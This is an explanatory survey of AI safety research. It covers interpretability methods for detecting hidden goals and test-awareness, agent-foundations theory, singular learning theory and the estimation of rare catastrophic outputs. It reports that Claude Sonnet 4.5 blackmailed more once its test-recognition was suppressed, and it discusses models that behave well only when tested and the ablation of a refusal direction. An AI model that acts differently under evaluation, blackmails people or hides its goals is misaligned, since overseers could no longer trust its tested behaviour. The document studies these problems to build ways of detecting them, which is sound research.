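In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given just after the team's announcement, Nanda (2025) stresses how crude the successful method was. It took the difference in activations between just two prompts, without averaging over many pairs. Tim Hua, who worked on a similar project, writes that Anthropic's researchers also steered with SAE features, and that one of their prompt pairs described a scenario as either fictional or real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its technical report on the model, covers how steering affected longer audits and "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave.

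Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features associated with artificial scenarios became active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed those features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

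That does not prove that the model misbehaved because it no longer recognised the test. Google DeepMind points out that the steering vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, which could cause bad behaviour in a model that would not otherwise show it. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. It also notes that several steering vectors in Anthropic's work completely stopped the model from mentioning the test but did not lead to blackmail. These vectors may have suppressed the remarks without removing the recognition, or they may have removed the recognition and the blackmail under other vectors had a different cause.

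Researchers can use model organisms to separate these explanations. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently in tests. Because researchers know how such a model behaves when it does not detect a test, they can see whether steering brings out that behaviour or something new.

Researchers can reasonably choose the steering vector that best suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested. If they instead chose the one that produced the most blackmail, they would be creating the result they were trying to measure.

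Even if the 8% is entirely genuine, it does not show that Sonnet 4.5 was worse than its predecessors. Transformer reports that the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when researchers suppressed its awareness of tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that its behaviour improved even in tests that gave it no context for telling them apart from real use. He concludes that awareness of testing had some effect but was not the main reason for the better scores.

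The problem soon recurred with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic explains it withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios because the model often said it recognised them as tests. More realistic scenarios would help, but Google DeepMind notes that models can recognise text written by AI, which rules out most easy ways of producing such scenarios.

### Translating activations into sentences

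To make a steering vector, researchers have to know which concept they are looking for. Some newer methods use a language model to describe activations in English, which may bring up things nobody thought to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four language models to answer questions about activations. An investigator can record activations from a suspect model and ask the oracle, for example, what that model is trying to achieve.

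The oracle's prompt contains the question and a question mark as a placeholder for each recorded activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds v to the placeholder's own activations h, having first rescaled v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For instance, if h has length 10 and v has length 4, the program multiplies v by 2.5 before adding it. This is the same operation as steering, applied to a model that has learned to report on the direction it receives.

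The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. Researchers can produce as many of these prediction examples as they like from ordinary text, because they don't have to label them by hand.

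Karvonen's team then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to conceal something. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, models followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. Across four tests, the best oracles matched or beat every white-box method, and on three they matched or beat black-box methods too.

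The oracles had seen no activations from models with such secrets during training, so they had learned something general. They are also easier to use than the earlier methods, which needed a separate procedure for each test. But at 21% accuracy, the oracles get the word wrong roughly four times in five, and an investigator who does not already know the secret has no obvious way to tell which answers to believe.

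An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. For example, if the prompt described an implausible scenario, the oracle could recover the gist and infer that the model must have noticed it was being tested, even if the model noticed nothing. The secret-word test is less vulnerable to this because the word never appears in the text.

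*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, to allow for a bias towards the option mentioned last, and use activations from three depths of the network. These checks help with inconsistent answers, but an oracle could pass them all by guessing from reconstructed text.

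Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic's researchers introduced in May 2026, do not need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector a into a description, and a reconstructor turns that description back into an activation vector â. Training adjusts both models to bring â closer to a. This resembles how an SAE works, except that the information must pass through English text instead of a short list of feature strengths. According to Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can try the method, this mostly unsupervised training is the key difference between NLAs and earlier work.

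A description that captures more of the activation should make reconstruction easier, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on. But a false description can also help. Suppose a model usually suspects a test when it reads a formal question about weapons. The verbalizer might learn to write "the model suspects a test" for all such questions, and the reconstructor might learn which activations normally go with that sentence. If the model suspected nothing on one of these questions, the sentence could still lead to a close reconstruction, because most of the activation represented weapons and formality.

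The developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to a particular sentence, and that the verbalizer could describe things that are not in the activation. NLAs are therefore most useful for suggesting hypotheses. If a description mentions that the model suspects it is being tested, researchers can use a probe to look for that representation, or suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

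### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed at full reverse engineering, moved in a similar direction over the following year. Lindsey writes in the team's 3 December 2026 update that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this research aims to detect misalignment that a model does not express in words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

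Lindsey's case starts with the needs of the company's safety researchers, who increasingly have to explain misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models. Lindsey also points to the recent incidents and to the fact that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

The team still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalises, and it has begun to describe model cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of only in terms of the smallest parts. Two of the best-known interpretability teams in industry have therefore stopped treating complete reverse engineering as their main aim. Both teams know the methods well, but their judgement also reflects how soon they expect to need results.

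### Can a task score measure understanding?

Some critics argue that this approach will favor projects with good scores, whether or not anyone learns something about the model. Working with activations already takes more effort than prompting a model or reading what it writes, and researchers would also have to beat those simpler methods on a safety task. A team can in principle ask both whether it understood the network better and whether it improved a safety measure, but the critics expect the second question to get most of the attention because it can be answered with a number. They argue that NLAs could fail on both counts, since no one can trace a description to a mechanism and a monitor based on the descriptions might report thoughts the model never had.

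Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers who search a model for a goal that others planted are trying to find out what is going on inside it. This test has flaws too. In the best-known version, the searchers received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of them could succeed with essentially a sophisticated text search. More generally, researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict the effect of an intervention and checking the result.

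Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin did this with a model trained to reason at length. They found that it differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where it wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. They guessed that the base model could already reconsider its work but had not learned when to. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to apply a steering vector that made the base model reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The experiment had a measurable result, but its purpose was to find out what training had taught the model.

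This answers the claim that task scores can reward only usefulness, but a successful prediction may require very little understanding. In other research, members of the team stopped a model from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from its activations. The result confirms that refusal depends on that direction, but it does not explain how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which a reverse engineer would also want to know.

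The Sonnet 4.5 case also gives the critics some support, because Google DeepMind's leading example came from a group that worked more freely than Google DeepMind advises others to. Lindsey's group started with an open question rather than a proxy task. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of relying on them during research. Another project he oversaw spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before it yielded something measurable, a direction in the activations that might make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's team attributes this success to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover, and still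 recommends stricter limits for most researchers.

Researchers who choose a proxy task also need a way to notice when it no longer reflects the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, agrees with its general direction but finds no answer to this problem. The team advises researchers to look for flaws in their own proxies but, according to the review, leaves open who should do so, when and how. Anthropic's alignment tests were proxies for how the model would behave in real use. Their failure was easy to notice because the rate of misalignment fell to zero. If it had fallen to a believable 3%, the researchers would have had less reason to suspect a problem.

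The reader who compared interpretability with the work of Newton and Darwin had a broader objection to the pragmatic approach. He distinguished engineering, which tries to improve models by whatever works, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He argued that engineering may reduce the risk, but only if developers are lucky, whereas science could let them know in advance whether a method will work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that measures such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. The first reader was not persuaded that such measures do more good than harm. He considered mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations almost the only robustly beneficial parts of AI safety research.

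## The case for a mathematical theory of agents

Interpretability researchers search models for goals, beliefs and deception, but nobody has an exact definition of any of them. Researchers in agent foundations consider this a serious gap. If a developer's working definition of deception is slightly wrong, training deception out of a capable model may only teach it to deceive in ways the definition misses. These researchers therefore look for mathematical definitions that would still hold for systems far more capable than today's.

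The field of agent foundations takes its name from a research agenda by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the agenda in December 2014. According to a later note on the page, MIRI put "Agent Foundations" in the agenda's title to distinguish it from a second agenda.

### Why an almost correct measure can fail

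John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight, it produced nails like lumps of steel.

The same thing can happen when developers train an AI system. Suppose they want a chatbot to give useful answers and notice that users find longer answers more useful. They train it to maximise the length of its answers, L, measured in hundreds of words. They don't know that the usefulness of an answer is L − 0.1L².

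| Length in words | Score in training | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | −20 |

If the developers have only seen answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, the correlation between length and usefulness in their data is above 0.99. A chatbot that picks the longest answer will do well when choosing among a few ordinary ones, but if it can write up to 2,000 words, it will write 2,000, which is the worst answer in the table. More data on ordinary answers might show that the gains are shrinking, but not what happens at 2,000 words.

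Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four ways in which a measure can fail, which they expect to appear roughly in this order as optimisation gets stronger:

- The measure is noisy. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find that the tallest are less good than their height suggested.
- The measure goes along with the goal without causing it. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
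- The relationship breaks down at extreme values, as it does for the chatbot.
- Another agent manipulates the measure. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test would be doing this.

A developer who has dealt with noise may therefore be unprepared for manipulation, which might not appear at all until models are more capable.

One partial remedy is a "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a set of options that people trust, such as answers written by experts, rather than always choosing the option with the highest score. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1 and f = 10%, that is one point. In the chatbot example, it would choose among the longest ordinary answers and never get near 2,000 words. But someone has to supply the trusted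 options and estimate c, and Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for such an agent to build the same caution into its successors.

Wentworth thinks the right definition can avoid the problem. He imagines engineers who want to stop a device's radio emissions from leaking its internal signals, so they require zero correlation between the two. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the emission is its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the signal was 0. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, which rules out every kind of statistical dependence, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signal from the emission. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name", and wants to find one for goals, optimisation and the other concepts that alignment relies on.

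The example shows that such definitions exist for some concepts, but not that one exists for human values, and Wentworth is unsure whether one does. He also acknowledges that markets produced good nails and cryptographers produced a secure cipher before anyone had the mathematics to explain why. He worries that people who succeed by luck don't know which parts of their method matter, and that people who fail may not notice until it is too late.

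### Agents inside the world they act on

In MIRI's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that even extensive tests cannot justify trust in a highly capable system, because it may find solutions that nobody imagined. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

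Soares and Fallenstein want developers to understand exactly what problem a system should solve, and why the system will solve it. Theorists can start on the first part now, but the second has to wait until the system exists. They compare this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no position determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the outcomes. No computer can search the whole tree, but his description makes clear what practical chess programs are approximating.

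The closest equivalent for general intelligence is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it is too small to hold a complete model of that world. It can also change itself, and its parts may work against each other. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) attempts to prove that AIXI fails as a model of such an agent in the ways people had claimed.

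Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, lets the agent prove this statement in advance and then act on it.

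Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme addresses the related problem of proving guarantees about how well learning agents perform, including agents in a world too complex to be among their hypotheses. *agent foundations*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum, suggests that this may need a new kind of probability theory, such as the infra-Bayesianism that Kosoy helped develop. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probabilities and plan for the worst one. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it treats the chance of heads as 40% when it considers a bet on heads, and as 60% when it considers a bet on tails.

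Demski and Garrabrant think puzzles like the banknote problem show that researchers have "the wrong basic concepts" of agency, and that it would be dangerous to build powerful systems while still relying on them. They don't expect future AI systems to fail by taking the wrong banknote. They compare their work to science rather than engineering, and note that evolution produced human brains without a theory of agency. MIRI has put less emphasis on such research since 2024, when it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

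### How theory could guide interpretability

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple problem to show why it matters whether people can understand a program. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. This is easy if we can understand the code, but otherwise we have to run the program and wait. For programs of a given length, there is a longest possible wait before a first 0, and as programs get longer, that wait grows faster than any computable function. In the worst case, no practical amount of testing is enough. Training need not produce the worst case, but it might produce a model that behaves well until it detects a sign that testing is over.

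Researchers who look inside such a model need to know what to look for. Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network may itself search for ways to achieve some goal, which may not be the one its developers intended. Wentworth argues that with exact definitions of optimisers and goals, researchers could check a trained model for such a search directly. Without these definitions, they have to rely on probes trained on examples of deception, and these probes are proxies too.

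No such definition of a goal is available yet. Theorists have made more progress on an agent's concepts and its model of the world.

### Concepts that carry over from one mind to another

Suppose people ask an AI system to make as much diamond as possible, defining diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are not basic, it has to work out what the instruction refers to. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. Interpretability researchers face a version of it when they look for a human concept in a network that may represent the world using different concepts.

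Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to carry over. They consider two minds that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each mind explains the connection between them with a latent variable, a quantity it infers instead of observing. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
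- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with both biases equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times to produce X₁ and another 1,000 times to produce X₂. The first batch helps to predict the second only because it reveals the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. Each batch will contain about 300 or about 700 heads, and either count makes the bias almost certain, so redundancy very nearly holds as well. Redundancy would fail if X₁ and X₂ were single flips, because a single head would still leave a 30% chance that the coin favours tails, reducing the uncertainty only from one bit to about 0.88 bits.

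Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the bias, while Bob uses another variable that satisfies mediation, such as a record of every flip in the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable always determines Alice's. Both batches contain the information about the bias, and any variable that makes the batches independent must contain all the information they share.

Only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. If Alice tracked both the bias and the result of the third flip, her variable would still satisfy mediation, but Bob could not work it out from the bias alone. Bob might use only X₁ or only X₂, so to guarantee translation, Alice's variable must be recoverable from each of them separately, which is the redundancy condition.

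The result holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and Carol notes which side came up more often in each of two batches of 1,000 flips. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the other, mostly because some coins are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

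If a concept that matters for alignment were a natural latent, people could refer to it and know that the AI system's concepts contained the same information. Temperature is a good candidate, because people can measure it in any region of a gas in equilibrium and it explains what distant regions have in common. Nobody has shown that honesty or human wellbeing is a natural latent. People and the AI system must also agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, which becomes less likely if the system understands those parts of the world much better than people do.

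Even when the conditions hold, researchers cannot use the theorem to locate the concept. Bob could work out the coin's bias from his memory of 1,000 flips, but he may never have counted the heads. Similarly, a network's activations might contain everything needed to work out a concept the network never uses.

### World models in agents that perform well

People use the term *world model* for everything from video generators to learned simulators, an ambiguity that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it for an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. Anyone who has these probabilities for every state and action can simulate the results of any plan. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must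 have such a model if it is good enough at a wide range of goals, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require one.

They assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current state. The agent has at least two actions and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. For every goal with up to n steps, including goals that it can meet in several ways, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time.

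The agent's behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent is optimal and about 0.09 if it does half as well as an optimal agent. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, the bound for the weaker agent falls to about 0.009. Even a mediocre agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can maintain its performance over long enough goals.

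The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a robot gets a stiff door open on 70% of its pushes, and a researcher wants to find this number from the robot's choices. She gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then open the door on at most r of ten pushes, or press a green button and then open it on more than r of ten pushes. The robot can choose the button but can't influence how the pushes turn out.

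When r is 6, the red option has a 35% chance of success and the green option 65%, so a good agent presses green. When r is 7, red has a 62% chance, so the agent switches to red. From this switch, the researcher learns that the median number of successes is seven, so each push succeeds with probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent might switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

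The result depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its behaviour may reveal nothing about these probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not the probability that it will.

In an experiment, agents were trained on varying amounts of experience in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate one would expect from the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a very small world.

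Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the assumptions. An agent that makes some of its choices at random must also contain a world model, provided δ is below one half, though the guaranteed estimate is less accurate. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that see only part of the world's state and shows that competence at a smaller and simpler set of goals is enough.

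An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. Such an agent must have learned a causal model, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose a light and a heater always come on together. An agent can plan around them without knowing whether one controls the other, unless someone might disconnect the light. This kind of competence is more relevant to safety, because developers want to know how a model will behave when conditions change.

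These theorems may make it possible to learn what an AI system knows without access to its weights. An overseer could ask the system to choose between goals, reconstruct the relevant part of its world model from its choices, and use that model to check whether a proposed plan is safe. This would be especially useful when the system understands the world better than the overseer does. The theorems also support interpretability. An agent's activations determine its behaviour, so any world model that can be recovered from its behaviour must also be present in its activations.

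Scale is a major obstacle. Even the experiment's world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and estimating each one takes a series of questions. A world described by just 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable procedures to future work.

### Do real networks have to obey the theorems?

Real networks are not ideal agents, which is a problem for some of the field's older results. Coherence theorems, for instance, show that if nobody can exploit a system's trades for a sure profit, it acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth describes trying to apply this to financial markets. Nobody can make a sure profit from an ideal market either, but he found a result in economics showing that such a market need not behave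 like any single agent. People often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as proof that every controller must model what it controls, but Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem counts even a policy of always taking the same action as a model.

The newer theorems are less vulnerable because they start from an agent's performance and do not assume that it is rational or has a particular design. If a network can achieve a wide enough range of long goals, it contains a world model, however messy its internals and whatever its training.

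That answer covers only systems that meet the performance condition. A language model that writes excellent programs but fails at some simple tasks does not meet it, and nobody knows how far the average-case result from the 20-state world extends. The theorems show only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

They also don't reveal the agent's goals. In the door example, the researcher gives the robot a goal and assumes that the robot tries to achieve it. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their procedure derives the world model from behaviour and a goal. A developer who suspects a model of hiding its goal cannot assume that it pursues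 the goals it is given. A model that is honest only in tests may also have exactly the same world model as one that is always honest.

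## The case for a theory of how networks learn

A theory of agents may describe what any capable agent must be like, but developers cannot use it to predict which agent their training will produce. Some researchers therefore want a theory of learning that would connect the training data to the structure that forms inside a network, and that structure to what the network does in new situations.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment depends on a theory of how networks learn, because most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data, and nobody understands how changes in that data affect a network's structure and behaviour. Further training can easily undo today's safety training, which suggests to them that safety training changes networks only superficially. They also worry that the mechanisms behind a model's good behaviour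 may break down in unfamiliar conditions sooner than those behind its capabilities.

### Why a simpler solution can win

Several of these researchers work at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory (SLT) to neural networks. SLT, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss near good solutions. The loss is the model's average error on the data, measured here as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If each setting of all the weights is a position in a landscape and the loss is the height there, good solutions lie at the bottom of valleys. In some valleys almost any small change to the weights increases the loss, while in others many small changes don't affect it.

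The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room a valley has at the bottom. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Take a network with only two weights, u and v:

- If the loss is u² + v², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is u², and v makes no difference, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

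When ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip loses only 90%. In an ordinary bowl-shaped valley every weight adds ½ to λ, while a weight that makes no difference adds nothing. A solution with λ = 50 is therefore about as complex as a conventional statistical model with 100 adjustable numbers, even if the network has billions of weights.

Most results in SLT concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every setting of the weights. After n examples, it has multiplied the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's loss. Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss in a valley keep much of their probability, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The valley's total probability is then roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

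F ≈ nL + λ log n

Valleys with lower free energy are more probable. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50, while solution B fits the data slightly better, with a loss of 0.09, but has λ = 500.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 14,756 | A |
| 590,000 | 59,664 | 59,744 | A |
| 610,000 | 61,666 | 61,561 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 96,908 | B |

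B becomes more probable than A when n / log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 450 / 0.01 = 45,000. This happens at about 600,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 590,000 examples, A is about e⁸⁰ times as probable as B, and at 610,000, B is about e¹⁰⁵ times as probable as A. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the switching point.

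Now suppose B follows a long specification with all its exceptions, while A relies on a shortcut that works for most of the training examples. With 500,000 examples, the learner would settle on the shortcut, even though B fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty for alignment, since human values have many exceptions, which leave room for shortcuts. The two losses differ by only 0.01, which might not alarm anyone, but the models could behave very differently on inputs unlike the training data.

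More data of the same kind eventually corrects the problem if B fits better. It does not help if two solutions fit equally well, as might a model that is always honest and one that is honest only in tests. The terms in L then cancel, and λ alone determines which solution is favoured, by a margin that grows with n. The theory cannot predict which of these two models that would be without measurements of both. The always-honest model has the advantage of not needing to detect tests, but a network that already recognises tests for some other reason may need little extra complexity to act on them.

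Real networks learn by adjusting their weights to reduce error, not by Bayesian inference, so they need not end up in the most probable region of weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others that suggests the two processes can still resemble each other. Small transformers (the type of network used for language models) trained on regression problems first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks. The formula would give this order if n stood for the number of training steps. Here the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a bias towards simplicity may help or harm alignment depending on which behaviour is simple.

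### Measuring complexity during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ through the training of two small transformers. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for such a network, so they estimated it by disturbing the weights. Starting from the current weights w\*, a program takes many small steps that combine random noise with a pull towards lower loss. A further pull, like a spring, keeps the weights close to w\*. The estimate is

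λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w\*),

where β sets how strongly the walk follows the loss rather than the noise. If nβ is 10,000 and the loss rises from 0.100 to an average of 0.105, the estimate is 50. If it rises to 0.150, the estimate is 500. In a roomy valley the noise does little damage, so the estimate is low.

One of the networks was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the curve of λ̂ to divide training into stages, and only afterwards checked what else had changed.

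They found five stages in the language model's training. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. In the third stage it formed attention heads that look back at the previous token, and in the fourth it formed induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text. The regression network first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples in its input, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of problem it saw in training.

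Other training runs produced similar divisions, and in the regression network standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. This is good evidence that λ̂ measures something real. However, not every stage matched an identifiable change, and λ̂ fell during some stages, although the simple trade-off between loss and complexity suggests it should rise. λ is also meaningful only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached. The researchers still got stable estimates, provided the pull toward the network's current weights was strong enough.

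The curve shows that something changed but not what, so a safety team might use it to decide which points in a training run to examine with interpretability tools. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues eventually want to choose training data so that a particular structure forms, which they call "patterning". They expect this to be harder with reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from the results of its own actions helps determine its own training data.

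### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, starts from the narrower question of how often a given model will do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting failures works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose the model fails on one input in a billion. A developer who tries a million inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. After a billion inputs, there is still a 37% chance of having seen none, and estimating the rate to within about 10% would take around 100 billion. Yet if users send the model a billion inputs a day, it will fail about once a day. A million tests would also almost certainly show no failures whether the true rate was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

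Knowing how the model works could make it much easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take roughly 10¹⁸.

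This shortcut depends on the conditions really being independent. If the first condition always brings about the other two, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC presumes that quantities are unrelated unless an explanation of the network gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revises the estimate. Such an explanation is heuristic because a further argument could still overturn the estimate. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed a second use for such explanations, flagging when something strange happens inside a model even if its output looks normal.

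Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random inputs of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish words. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens that ranked first with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They estimated the true probabilities from 2³² runs (about 4.3 billion) and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536). The rarest tokens would rank first only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimates of their true probabilities are rough.

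Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the output more likely, then weights the results to correct for the change. A hit on an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original counts for a thousandth. A third method used a presumption of independence. It recorded the model's final activations, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part as though they were independent. This can turn 65,536 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

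Importance sampling, which searches for triggering inputs, was the most accurate. The recombination method, which is the closest to ARC's theory, did worse but still better than naive sampling. A simple baseline that fitted a bell curve did hardly better than guessing the same probability for every token.

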